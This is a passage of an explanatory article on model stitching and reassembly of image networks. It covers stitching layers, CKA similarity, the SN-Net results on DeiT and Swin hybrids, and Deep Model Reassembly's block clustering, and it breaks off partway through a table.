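# Stitchable networks and model reassembly: what they show about the compatibility of trained networks

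## What does it mean to join parts of two trained networks?

Model stitching is the practice of cutting trained neural networks into parts and joining parts of different networks into a new network, called a hybrid. The join usually needs a small extra layer to convert the first part's output into the form the second part takes as input. Researchers first used stitching to find out whether two networks had learned the same thing. Engineers later used it to build useful models with less computation than training them from scratch. *Deep Model Reassembly* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) built image classifiers from parts of unrelated public models. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) joined small and large versions of one model so that a single network could run with many different amounts of computation. How readily hybrids work, and how much extra training they need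 first, is direct evidence on whether separately trained networks have interchangeable parts.

### Layers, blocks and stages

A neural network is a calculation done in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The numbers a layer puts out for one input are its activations, which are the network's internal representation of that input at that layer.

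Image networks come in two main designs. A convolutional network lays a grid over the image and keeps a list of numbers for each grid position. A transformer, also the standard design for language models, cuts its input into pieces (tokens) and keeps a list for each piece. The length of that list is the layer's width. A plain transformer has the same width throughout, while convolutional networks usually get wider as they go. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, shrinks its grid and lengthens its lists at three points. The last takes it from 14 × 14 positions with 1,024 numbers each to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048. The layers between two such points form a stage. A block is a run of consecutive layers treated as one movable part, and it may be as long as a stage or as short as one repeating unit of the design.

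Layers at different depths do different work, so it matters where one cuts a network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured this with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an image's category from weighted sums of one layer's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. On ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 categories, probes on ResNet-50 misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Early activations contain the information needed to identify the category, but not yet in a form that a linear classifier can use.

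### Cutting and joining

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so a network is a composition of functions. Take a network *f* with twelve blocks:

f = f₁₂ ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

The sign ∘ means "applied to the result of", so the image enters on the right, at f₁. A cut after the sixth block gives a head, f₆ ∘ … ∘ f₁, which turns an image into activations, and a tail, f₁₂ ∘ … ∘ f₇, which turns those activations into an answer. Now cut a second network *g* as well. A hybrid takes the head H of *f* and the tail T of *g* and puts a stitching layer S between them:

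hybrid = T ∘ S ∘ H

Here *f* is the source and *g* is the target. The two networks can be cut at different depths. For example, a head of four blocks can feed a tail of six, making the hybrid shallower than either parent. Longer chains are built the same way, with one stitching layer at each join.

The most obvious reason to use S is that the two networks may differ in width. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used versions of one small ResNet whose first layers output 32, 64 or 128 numbers per position, and a block built to take 64 numbers cannot take 128. S is still needed when the widths match, because the order of the numbers is arbitrary and can differ between training runs. The number that responds to stripes may be 17th in one network and 203rd in another.

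The scale of a network's features is partly arbitrary. Doubling one feature and halving the weights applied to it changes nothing downstream. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form. Let X be a table of activations, with one row per input, and W the weights of the next layer, which computes XW. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged. A can reorder, rescale or mix the features, so two networks can compute the same thing with very different activation values. In practice, this freedom is limited. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting weights agree fairly well on the few directions in which their activations vary most.

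Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined parts of different networks without converting the activations passed between them. AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, misclassifies 43% of ImageNet's validation images. When its later layers received activations from other networks, the error rose above 99%, close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories.

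The usual stitching layer is a single linear map, sometimes with a constant added. In a convolutional network it is a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same map at every grid position; in a transformer it applies the same map to every token. If the grids differ in size, a resizing step comes first. Between two transformers of width 768, the map has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000, compared with tens of millions in a whole network of that kind. The layer is deliberately small, so it has little capacity to learn the task by itself. It can reorder, rescale and mix features, but it cannot recover information that the head has discarded.

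### From a test of similarity to a way of building networks

Lenc and Vedaldi devised the stitching layer as a test of equivalence. They reasoned that if a simple map lets the target's tail work on the source's activations, the two heads have captured much the same visual information. Bansal and colleagues revived the test in 2021 and scored each hybrid by its stitching penalty, which is the hybrid's error minus the intact target's error. Researchers disagree about how much a working hybrid proves about similarity. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) warn that engineers' hybrids may work without any underlying similarity.

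One can also compare two networks without joining them. The common tool is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues brought to neural networks. It starts by running the same inputs through both networks. Within each network it then computes how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and finally it asks whether the two tables of similarities agree. With X and Y as the two sets of activations, each column shifted to have mean zero, the linear version is

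CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the features, rotating them or rescaling them all by one factor leaves it unchanged, which disposes of much of the arbitrariness described above. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still counts it among the most widely used measures.

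CKA takes little compute, but its reliability depends on the design of the network. Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies of a small ResNet from different random starts and tested whether CKA would match a layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. It did so 96% of the time, compared with 35% for small vision transformers. Bansal and colleagues point out that appending a thousand random numbers to every activation list lowers CKA, although a stitching layer could simply ignore them. A linear probe is also limited for this purpose, because it measures how easily a label can be read at one layer, not whether another network's next block could use that layer's activations.

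Engineers had a more practical reason to join networks. Developers usually publish a design in a few sizes, all trained with the same recipe, and such a set is called a model family. DeiT, a family of image transformers, has three main members, each with twelve blocks. Pan and colleagues list each member's FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one image, and its top-1 accuracy, the share of ImageNet test images for which the model's first answer is correct.

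| Model | Weights | FLOPs per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.7 million | 1.3 billion | 72.1% |
| DeiT-S | 22.1 million | 4.6 billion | 79.8% |
| DeiT-B | 86.6 million | 17.6 billion | 81.8% |

Such models come in three sizes, but the devices that run them vary much more. Pan and colleagues point out that one app in Google's store has to serve tens of thousands of different Android devices. A phone that can handle 12 billion operations per image has to run DeiT-S, which uses less than half of that capacity. Training an intermediate model from scratch takes 300 epochs (passes through the training images) with the standard recipe, and every new size needs its own training run. Compressing a large model also yields one size at a time. Neural architecture search can produce many sizes at once by training one very large network that contains the smaller ones, but this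 takes a lot of computation. Pan and colleagues cite 1,200 GPU hours for one such system.

A hybrid joins blocks from two trained models to fill the gap in compute between them. Six blocks of DeiT-S followed by six of DeiT-B take 11.2 billion operations, and moving the point where they join changes the number of operations in small steps. The complete models that supply the blocks are called anchors. They can come from one family, such as DeiT, or from a model zoo, which is a public collection of trained models of many designs.

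### How independent, and how much training?

When two networks are joined and the result works, this can be trivial or surprising, depending first on how much the networks had in common beforehand. The cases below are ordered roughly from least to most independent.

- Copies of one base model. Somebody trains one network, then continues the training in two directions, or saves it at two moments. Bansal and colleagues joined snapshots of one ResNet after 40, 80 and 160 epochs. The extreme case is the self-stitch control, a stitching layer inserted into a single model, which measures what the added layer does when there is no second network.
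- Same recipe, different seed or size. The seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. With two seeds and one design, Bansal and colleagues found penalties of at most about 3 percentage points of error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. DeiT-S and DeiT-B belong here too.
- Same data, different design or objective. The objective is whatever quantity training tries to improve. Bansal and colleagues joined a ResNet-50 that had learned ImageNet's labels to others that had learned from the same images without labels, with penalties of up to 5 points.
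- Different data and objective. Lenc and Vedaldi took heads from a network that had learned to recognise kinds of places, and put AlexNet's tail on them.
- Different kinds of input, such as a head for images and a tail for text. The two networks have then never seen even the same sort of data.

Lenc and Vedaldi's results show why shared training data belongs on this scale, and why its effect depends on depth. When the networks were joined after the first convolutional layer, the head trained on places did as well as AlexNet's own, with 43% error. After the fifth layer, its error was 65%, against 50% for a head trained on ImageNet. A third head, from a network trained on both collections of images, gave 52%. Training the source network on the target's kind of data, even mixed with other images, therefore removed most of the mismatch. Many public image models were trained on ImageNet at some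 stage, so two models from different laboratories may be less independent than their names suggest.

The order of the cases is only approximate, because the definitions don't determine whether a change of design does more harm than a change of data.

Hybrids also differ in how much training they need before they work. The least demanding method needs none in the usual sense, because it solves for the stitching layer directly. One runs a hundred or so images through both networks, records the source's activations A and the target's activations B at the two cuts, and finds the matrix M that brings AM as close as possible to B. This is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A (a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix). Pan and colleagues report that solving it takes a few seconds on one processor. The calculation uses no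 labels. If the hybrid works at once, the source's activations already contained, up to a linear map, a good approximation of the inputs the target's tail was trained on.

The next method trains only the stitching layer, using the hybrid's final answers, and keeps both borrowed parts frozen. This usually gives better accuracy than the closed-form map, but it is slightly weaker evidence that the networks are compatible. The layer can learn to send the tail any activations that produce right answers, even if they don't resemble what the tail received in its original network.

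Full fine-tuning, at the top of the scale, lets every weight in the hybrid change, including those in the borrowed blocks. It often gives much better accuracy, but that accuracy is much weaker evidence that the original parts were compatible. Bansal and colleagues showed this with an untrained 164-layer ResNet. They froze its random early layers and trained fresh later layers on top. The later layers had enough freedom to make up for the random ones, so this test could fail to distinguish random early layers from trained ones. When they trained only a stitching layer, random early layers did perform worse, particularly when the cut was deep, but the penalty was low when the cut was near the input.

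A hybrid that needs full fine-tuning supports the claim that its blocks are a good starting point for training. This can be very useful to an engineer, but it is a weaker claim than that the blocks already fit together. A single system can support both claims to different degrees. The best hybrid of Yang and colleagues reached 78.6% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet with its borrowed blocks frozen and 83.2% after end-to-end training. The 78.6% figure is the better guide to how well the blocks matched when they were joined.

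## How does a stitchable neural network work?

Pan and colleagues built their stitchable network (SN-Net) so that a device could store one network and run it with many different amounts of computation. SN-Net consists of three complete networks, called anchors, with small stitching layers between them. Each image takes one route, which either stays inside one anchor or starts in one anchor, crosses a stitching layer and ends in a larger anchor. Changing the route changes the amount of computation, and the switch is immediate because every part is already in memory.

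SN-Net's main results relied on full fine-tuning and on anchors that had a lot in common, so on their own they are weak evidence about independently trained networks. Some ablations (experiments that change or remove one part of a method) are more informative because they show which hybrids worked with less training and which joins went wrong.

### The anchors

The main experiments use DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced the three as one network design at three widths. DeiT-Ti represents each token with 192 numbers, DeiT-S with 384 and DeiT-B with 768. The number of attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, grows in proportion from 3 to 6 to 12. All three networks learned from the same ImageNet images and labels, so they rank low on the scale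 of independence.

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose anchors from the same pretraining domain, and they recommend this as a general rule. Their intuition is that models pretrained on different tasks, such as classifying ImageNet images and detecting objects in COCO images, would have representations too different for a simple layer to connect. They did not test this with mismatched anchors.

### Computing the first stitching layer

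SN-Net's stitching layers are 1 × 1 convolutions. A layer between DeiT-S and DeiT-B has 384 × 768 = 294,912 weights, about 1.3% as many as DeiT-S. A layer between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S has 73,728.

A new layer normally starts with random weights. SN-Net's stitching layers start instead from the least-squares map M = A⁺B, with the source's activations A and the target's activations B taken from 100 training images. A case small enough to work by hand has a source with two features, a target with one, and three inputs. The source's activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the target's values are 2, 0 and 3. M then has two weights, m₁ and m₂. The first input calls for m₁ = 2, the second for m₂ = 0 and the third for m₁ + m₂ = 3. No pair of weights satisfies all three, so least squares minimises the total squared error:

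(m₁ − 2)² + m₂² + (m₁ + m₂ − 3)²

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

2m₁ + m₂ = 5

m₁ + 2m₂ = 3

The solution is m₁ = 7/3 and m₂ = 1/3.

| Source activations | Target value | Output of the map | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 7/3 | +1/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 8/3 | −1/3 |

The pseudoinverse gives the same answer in one multiplication. When the columns of A are independent, as they are here, A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Its two rows are (2, −1, 1)/3 and (−1, 2, 1)/3, and multiplying them by the target values 2, 0 and 3 gives 7/3 and 1/3.

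In the real case, the target has 768 features, each with its own column of M, so the calculation solves 768 such problems with the same A. DeiT cuts an image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds one token for the category, which makes 197 tokens, so 100 images supply up to 19,700 rows. Each column has only 384 weights to match that many values, so some error will almost certainly remain.

The harm done by the error depends on how the target's next layers use the numbers. If, in the small example, they only separate values above 1 from values below 1, the error is harmless, because the outputs 7/3, 1/3 and 8/3 fall on the same sides as 2, 0 and 3. If the dividing line is 0.2 instead, the hybrid gets the second input wrong, because the map puts it at 1/3 when it should be below the line. The weights 2.5 and 0.1 would fix this, with outputs of 2.5, 0.1 and 2.6. Their total squared error is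 0.42, compared with 0.33 for the least-squares solution, so the map that fits the target's activations best doesn't always give the best answers. Least squares counts errors in every feature equally, while the tail may be very sensitive to some features and barely sensitive to others.

Pan and colleagues found that, with least-squares maps and no further training, some DeiT hybrids performed quite well and others badly, and the curve of accuracy against computation was unstable. The hybrids that worked are the paper's best evidence of compatibility, since they needed no further training. The unstable curve shows that this compatibility was patchy even between models of one family.

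The least-squares map is also a good starting point for further training. *Supplementary Material for Stitchable Neural Networks* compares random starting weights with maps computed from 50, 100 and 200 images, training each version for 50 epochs. All three maps gave better results than the random weights, and using more images brought no further gain. Pan, Cai and Zhuang chose 100 images to limit memory use.

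### From narrow to wide, or from wide to narrow

Every SN-Net hybrid starts in the smaller anchor and ends in the larger one because of what a linear map can do when the anchors' widths differ.

A linear map from one number to two, such as x → (2x, 5x), can only produce points on a single line in the plane, whatever its weights. Similarly, the outputs of a linear map from 384 numbers to 768 all lie in a slice of at most 384 dimensions within the 768-dimensional space that DeiT-B's blocks were trained to use. Adding a constant shifts the slice but doesn't enlarge it. A perfect match is therefore impossible unless DeiT-B's own activations happen to lie in such a slice, but an approximate match can still be good if they vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The restriction applies only at the join. A transformer block adds a non-linear function of its input to that input, so the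 activations can leave the slice after one block.

The reverse map loses information. For example, the map (x, y) → x + y turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into 3, and no later layer can distinguish them. A linear map from 768 numbers to 384 must merge inputs in this way along at least 384 independent directions. If two breeds of dog differed along one of those directions, the hybrid can no longer use that difference to distinguish them.

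Whether the stitch goes from DeiT-S to DeiT-B or the reverse, at most 384 numbers per token carry information across it. DeiT-S learned over 300 epochs to fit the information it uses into 384 numbers. When DeiT-B comes first, the stitching layer has to reduce 768 numbers to 384 with one linear map, and the result has to be in a form that DeiT-S's later blocks can use.

In the DeiT ablation, too, small-to-large hybrids did better in most cases, while large-to-small hybrids gave an erratic performance curve, particularly between DeiT-S and DeiT-B. Pan and colleagues suggest that large-to-small stitching loses information, which makes training harder, and add that designers usually make networks wider with depth. The second reason hardly applies to DeiT, since each DeiT model has the same width throughout. Small-to-large stitching isn't always better, since Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) later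 found in *Stitched ViTs are Flexible Vision Backbones* that large-to-small hybrids did better when the compute budget was low.

### Which blocks may join

Three anchors with twelve blocks each allow 3 × 12 × 12 = 432 pairings of a source block with a target block, even if every hybrid starts in a smaller anchor and ends in a larger one. Pan and colleagues use two rules to reduce this number.

The first rule allows only anchors of neighbouring size to join, so DeiT-Ti connects to DeiT-S and DeiT-S to DeiT-B. Without this rule, their method produces 732 networks, including direct joins from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-B and chains through all three anchors. The accuracy of these networks also fell between that of the anchors, but most did no better than hybrids of neighbours. The same 50 epochs of training had to cover ten times as many networks, which may partly explain this result. Sanyal, Iyer and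 colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, confirmed the rule for DeiT but found that joining the smallest Swin model directly to the largest was up to 0.9 points better.

The second rule keeps joins between blocks at similar depths. A window covers two adjacent positions in each anchor. Either source position in the window may connect to either target position, and all of these connections share one stitching layer. The window then moves along by one block. Twelve blocks give eleven windows and 34 different connections: twelve between equal positions, eleven with the source one position further on, and eleven with it one position further back. Two pairs of anchors therefore give 68 hybrids, and the three anchors themselves bring the total to 71 networks. The 22 stitching layers have about 4.1 million weights in total, which accounts for almost all of the difference between the anchors' 114.4 million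 and SN-Net's 118.4 million.

Wider windows yield more hybrids from fewer stitching layers. The supplement reports non-overlapping windows of two, three and four blocks, which give 51, 75 and 99 networks. Most of these performed about equally well, but the widest window produced some bad hybrids. With a window of four, one linear map handles sixteen connections, including some between blocks three positions apart. Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to this, because the activations that the layer must convert differ more from one another. In these models, depth therefore limits which blocks fit together. A source block can be compatible with one target block but a poor match for its neighbour, at least when the connections share a stitching layer.

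The depth that blocks come from matters even when they all come from one model. Pan and colleagues trained a DeiT-B while randomly skipping many of its blocks, so that it had practice working without some of them. It reached 81.4% accuracy with all its blocks, 52.7% without the last six, and 0.2%, close to random guessing, without the first six. With every other block removed, it reached 72.7% using 8.9 billion operations per image, while one SN-Net hybrid reaches 72.6% using 2.1 billion. The comparison favours SN-Net, which had trained on the routes it was tested on, but it shows why one can't get a range of model sizes just by deleting blocks from a large transformer.

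### Training 71 networks together

Once the stitching layers have their starting weights, all 71 networks go through training together. Each step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of 1,024 training images.
2. Choose one of the 71 networks at random.
3. Run the images through that network and compare its answers with the correct labels and with the answers of a teacher, a separate convolutional network called RegNetY-160.
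4. Adjust the weights along the route that the images took.

Training a network to reproduce a teacher's answers is called distillation. The last part adjusts the borrowed blocks as well as the stitching layers, so this is full fine-tuning. Training for fifty epochs took about 110 GPU hours on V100 cards, and measuring the accuracy of all the networks took another three.

The networks share the 50 epochs of training. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so 50 epochs come to roughly 58,600 steps, or 825 for each network, which is about 0.7 of an epoch. This is enough because a step taken for one hybrid also trains blocks that many others use. With 15 epochs in total, many hybrids already performed well. Going to 30, 50 and 100 epochs improved all of them, most of all those close to DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S.

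Sharing weights could also reduce accuracy, since an adjustment that helps one route may hurt another. Pan and colleagues saw no significant interference. After joint training, DeiT-B on its own scored 81.9%, up from 81.8%, and DeiT-S scored 79.5%, down from 79.8%. DeiT-Ti lost more, falling from 72.1% to 70.6%.

The sampling plausibly explains that drop. Of the 71 networks, 35 end in DeiT-B and 35 end in DeiT-S, so the final layers of both anchors train on about half of all steps. Only DeiT-Ti itself ends in DeiT-Ti, so its final layers train on one step in 71. Its first block also trains whenever one of the 34 hybrids that continue into DeiT-S is sampled. DeiT-Ti's early layers therefore change to suit the later layers of DeiT-S, while its own later layers get few updates to adapt. Pan and colleagues also suspect the sampling and suggest that a better scheme would help.

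"Stitchable Neural Networks" also tested an alternative called sandwich sampling, in which every step trains a hybrid together with both of its anchors, and the larger anchor acts as the teacher. This raised the accuracy of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, as expected from the explanation above, although the change of teacher may also have contributed. Most hybrids did worse, and each step trained three networks instead of one.

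When Pan and colleagues replaced the anchors' pretrained weights with random ones, the same procedure failed to converge within ten epochs. The short joint training therefore couldn't have produced these networks without the pretrained weights. The failure doesn't show that the pretrained blocks matched each other, because training 71 overlapping networks from random weights is much harder than training any one of them.

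### The DeiT results

Pan and colleagues also trained several networks of the same shapes from scratch, for 300 epochs each. The table compares these with the SN-Net versions. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the accuracy at the same amount of compute on a straight line between the two anchors, using their accuracy after joint training.

| Blocks | FLOPs (billions) | Trained from scratch | SN-Net | Straight line |
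|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Ti | 1.3 | 72.1% | 70.6% | – |
| 9 Ti + 3 S | 2.1 | 75.9% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| 6 Ti + 6 S | 2.9 | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| 3 Ti + 9 S | 3.8 | 79.4% | 78.2% | 77.3% |
| 12 S | 4.6 | 79.8% | 79.5% | – |
| 9 S + 3 B | 7.9 | 79.4% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 6 S + 6 B | 11.2 | failed | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| 3 S + 9 B | 14.3 | 80.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| 12 B | 17.6 | 81.8% | 81.9% | – |

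If a server sends each image to DeiT-S or DeiT-B at random, its average compute and accuracy lie on the straight line between the two models. Sending 51% of the images to DeiT-B takes an average of 11.2 billion operations per image and gives 80.7% accuracy. A hybrid has to beat that accuracy to be worth building, unless the device needs to use the same amount of compute for every image. The hybrid with six blocks from each model beats it by 0.8 percentage points. The corresponding hybrid of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S is 1.6 points above its line.

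Hybrids with nine blocks from the smaller model fall just below the line in both halves of the table. The DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S hybrid looks particularly poor next to the original DeiT-Ti, since it takes about 60% more computation and gains only half a point of accuracy.

At the other end, the hybrid with three blocks of DeiT-S and nine of DeiT-B reaches 82.0% with 81% of DeiT-B's computation. This is 0.1 points higher than DeiT-B, or about 50 of the 50,000 test images, so it is safer to treat their accuracy as equal. DeiT-S's first three blocks thus replaced DeiT-B's first three with no measurable loss. Early layers were also the easiest to exchange in the experiments of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues.

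Whether a hybrid is more accurate than a network of the same shape trained from scratch depends on the size of the anchors. Hybrids of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S are less accurate by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Hybrids of DeiT-S and DeiT-B are more accurate by 0.6 and 1.7 points, but the hybrid with six blocks from each can't be compared because the scratch run failed with an undefined error value. Pan and colleagues speculate that the wider accuracy gap between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S leaves more room for training from scratch to find something better.

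However, the scratch-trained networks in the lower half of the table were weak baselines. The one shaped like nine blocks of DeiT-S and three of DeiT-B scored 79.4%, less than plain DeiT-S, which uses 42% less computation. These networks double in width at a single point partway through, and the standard training recipe seems to handle that badly. The hybrids' higher scores show that pretrained blocks make an awkward shape trainable, which is useful, but not that hybrids are as good as a well-designed network of the same size.

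Some of the 0.6 and 1.7 points may come from the teacher used to train SN-Net rather than from stitching. Touvron and colleagues found that using a teacher's top answer as the training label raised their three DeiT models from 72.2%, 79.8% and 81.8% to 74.3%, 80.9% and 83.0%. Pan and colleagues don't state whether the scratch runs also had a teacher, but their scratch figures for the three anchors match those of DeiT without a teacher almost exactly. The teacher's contribution was probably modest, since DeiT-B gained only 0.1 points during the same joint training.

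Pan and colleagues claim that stitching reduces training by a factor of about 22. Training all 71 networks separately would take 71 × 300 = 21,300 epochs, whereas training three anchors and then doing one joint run takes 3 × 300 + 50 = 950. The number of stored weights falls by about the same factor, from 2,630 million to 118 million. These savings apply to someone who wants the whole range of sizes. Someone who needs a single intermediate size could instead train that network alone for 300 epochs, which gives a better model at the small end of the range.

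### How much did the borrowed blocks have to change?

All the SN-Net figures in the table come from full fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues also tried freezing the anchors and training only the stitching layers. This was promising for some hybrids, but training the whole network gave better results, so they made that the default. Within this family, some pairs of blocks needed only a trained linear map to work together, while others also needed changes to the blocks themselves.

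Joint training limits how far the blocks can adapt to any one partner. DeiT-S's blocks must work with the same weights whether they run alone, as the tail behind DeiT-Ti or as the head in front of DeiT-B. Fine-tuning a single hybrid doesn't impose this constraint, so SN-Net's full fine-tuning is somewhat better evidence of compatibility than fine-tuning one hybrid alone would be.

It is still much weaker evidence than a result with frozen blocks. DeiT-S and DeiT-B kept their accuracy, but their activations could still have changed. Training on routes that cross from one anchor to another pushes both anchors towards representations that a linear map can convert between, even if their original representations weren't like that. None of the ablations measures how far the anchors' representations moved in this way.

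### Swin, LeViT and ResNet

Swin is a family of image transformers that work in stages, as convolutional networks do. Pan and colleagues used versions of Swin-Ti, Swin-S and Swin-B pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which is larger than the ordinary ImageNet dataset. They avoided the versions pretrained on ordinary ImageNet because those versions of Swin-S and Swin-B are almost equally accurate (83.1% and 83.5%), although Swin-S needs 8.7 billion operations and Swin-B needs 15.4 billion. Hybrids between two anchors have little accuracy to gain when the larger anchor is hardly better than the smaller one.

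Stitching Swin requires two changes to the method. First, joins stay within a stage, and only in the first three stages, so that the grids on both sides match. Second, because the anchors differ in depth, a block in the shallower model has to pair with more than one block in the deeper model. Sanyal and colleagues count 12 blocks in Swin-Ti and 24 in each of the other two anchors. Stitching them gives 38 hybrids, and after 50 epochs their accuracy filled the range between the anchors, much as with DeiT. For families with stages, Pan and colleagues set the learning rate of the borrowed blocks to a tenth of the stitching layers' rate. The blocks therefore changed more slowly, but this was still full fine-tuning. Swin is in the same place as DeiT on the scale of independence.

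A hybrid of LeViT-192 and LeViT-256, two small and fast transformers, reached 80.7% accuracy with 977 million operations. BigNASModel-XL, a network found by neural architecture search, reached 80.9% with 1,040 million. Pan and colleagues say that search took more than 2,000 GPU hours. Their figure of about 110 hours for their own method is for DeiT, and it excludes the time others had already spent training the anchors.

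The anchors are more independent when ResNet-18 is joined to ResNet-50, and especially when it is joined to Swin-Ti, which connects a convolutional network to a transformer. Pan and colleagues' rule still requires the anchors to come from the same pretraining domain, so they differ in design but were trained on similar data. All of these models are shallow and allow only a few hybrids. Pan and colleagues trained the hybrids for 30 epochs and report that they performed well with an amount of computation between those of the two anchors.

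Sanyal and colleagues later gave exact figures for a similar pair, ResNet-18 and Swin-B. They chose the joins with their own method and fine-tuned for 50 epochs under SN-Net's settings. Their largest hybrid reached 84.7%, but it took 17.1 billion operations, compared with 15.4 billion for Swin-B alone. Because so much of the computation came from Swin-B, we can't learn much about the ResNet blocks from that accuracy. The smallest hybrid is more informative. It reached 79.6% with 3.4 billion operations, less than a quarter of what Swin-B needs, so it can have used only a small part of the transformer. Fine-tuned convolutional blocks can evidently produce activations that a transformer's later blocks can use, although the result doesn't show how well the two fitted before fine-tuning.

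## How does deep model reassembly combine unrelated models?

Deep Model Reassembly (DeRy), a method by Yang and colleagues, starts with 30 pretrained models of mixed designs and uses an algorithm to decide where to cut them and which pieces to join, whereas Pan and colleagues picked anchors that they expected to fit together. DeRy first cuts every model into four blocks and sorts all the blocks into four sets, on the assumption that the blocks within a set are interchangeable. It then builds a hybrid by taking one block from each set, within limits on the number of weights and FLOPs. The stitching layers are 1 × 1 convolutions, as in SN-Net.

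DeRy is designed to make use of a whole model zoo. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models on four image tasks and found that no single model was best at all four. Combining the outputs of several models takes more computation with each model added. Merging their weights works only if their designs are identical or closely related. A hybrid can mix designs and still takes about as much computation to run as one model. *Towards Personalized Federated Learning via Heterogeneous Model Reassembly* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later applied the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train their own networks without pooling their data.

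### Measuring how alike two blocks are

Two functions are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. This definition doesn't work for blocks of different widths, because they can't receive the same input. Yang and colleagues ask instead whether two blocks turn similar inputs into similar outputs. They call the answer functional similarity:

S(B, B′) = s(X, X′) + s(B(X), B′(X′))

Here X and X′ are the input activations of blocks B and B′ when their complete models process the same images. B(X) and B′(X′) are the blocks' output activations, and s is linear CKA. Since CKA ranges from 0 to 1, S ranges from 0 to 2.

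The formula is less strict than the definition it comes from. Yang and colleagues define functional similarity as the similarity of two blocks' outputs, on condition that the similarity of their inputs exceeds a threshold. They then use Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of turning a condition into an extra term, to get the plain sum of the two similarities. High input similarity can therefore make up for low output similarity, and vice versa. Two blocks with input similarity 0.9 and output similarity 0.5 score 1.4, the same as two blocks with 0.7 for both, although the first pair receive nearly the same representation and produce much less similar ones.

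DeRy runs each model separately on a twentieth of ImageNet's training images, about 64,000, and stores the CKA between the layers of different models. Scoring any pair of blocks then takes two look-ups and an addition. No block receives another model's activations during this stage, so the score S only predicts whether two blocks are interchangeable, and only a working hybrid can confirm that they are. The prediction may be less accurate for the transformers in the zoo, because CKA often failed to match corresponding layers of small vision transformers in Balogh and Jelasity's test.

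### Sorting the blocks into sets

There are 1,771 ways to cut a 24-layer model into four blocks, and more than five billion ways to cut three such models at once. DeRy can't try them all. It starts from random cuts and alternates between two steps:

1. Clustering. Each set has one representative, the block with the highest total similarity to the others in the set. Every block joins the set whose representative it most resembles, and each set then chooses its representative again.
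2. Partition. Each cut moves one layer forward or one layer back if that raises the total similarity between the blocks and the representatives of their sets.

A size limit keeps a model's blocks roughly equal. With four blocks and the default tolerance of 20%, no block may exceed 30% of its model's size.

Suppose P, Q and R are models with 24 layers each, and P2 is the second block of P. P2 and P3 are the representatives of the second and third sets, and Q's middle cut comes after layer 12. The table uses invented CKA values to show what happens if the cut moves to layer 13.

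| Q's middle cut | Inputs of Q2 and P2 | Activations at the middle cut | Outputs of Q3 and P3 | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 2.95 |
| After layer 13 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 3.35 |

The value at the cut counts twice in the total because Q2's output is also Q3's input. Moving the cut raises the total by 0.4 and lengthens Q2 to seven layers, just under the limit of 7.2, so the cut moves. Q's layer 13 evidently corresponds better than layer 12 to the place where P is cut.

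This kind of search stops at the first arrangement that no single step can improve, which may not be the best one. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat it 200 times from different random cuts and keep the best result. In the notes to their code, they warn that the sets and the final hybrids may still vary between runs, slightly affecting performance.

When Yang and colleagues applied the procedure to the model zoo, it sorted layers into sets largely by depth. For example, the earliest layers of very different networks all ended up in one set. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks learn similar patterns at similar stages. This agrees with the SN-Net results, where the joins that went wrong were between layers at distant depths.

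### Choosing blocks within a budget

A hybrid must contain exactly one block from each set and exactly one from each of the four depth positions, arranged in order of depth. If the sets in the example follow depth exactly, the first block can be P1, Q1 or R1, and so on, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, including the three original models. Without these constraints, any four of the twelve blocks could go in any order, which gives 11,880 combinations.

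Suppose now that the blocks have these sizes:

| Model | Weights in blocks 1 to 4 (millions) | Total weights (millions) | FLOPs per block (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
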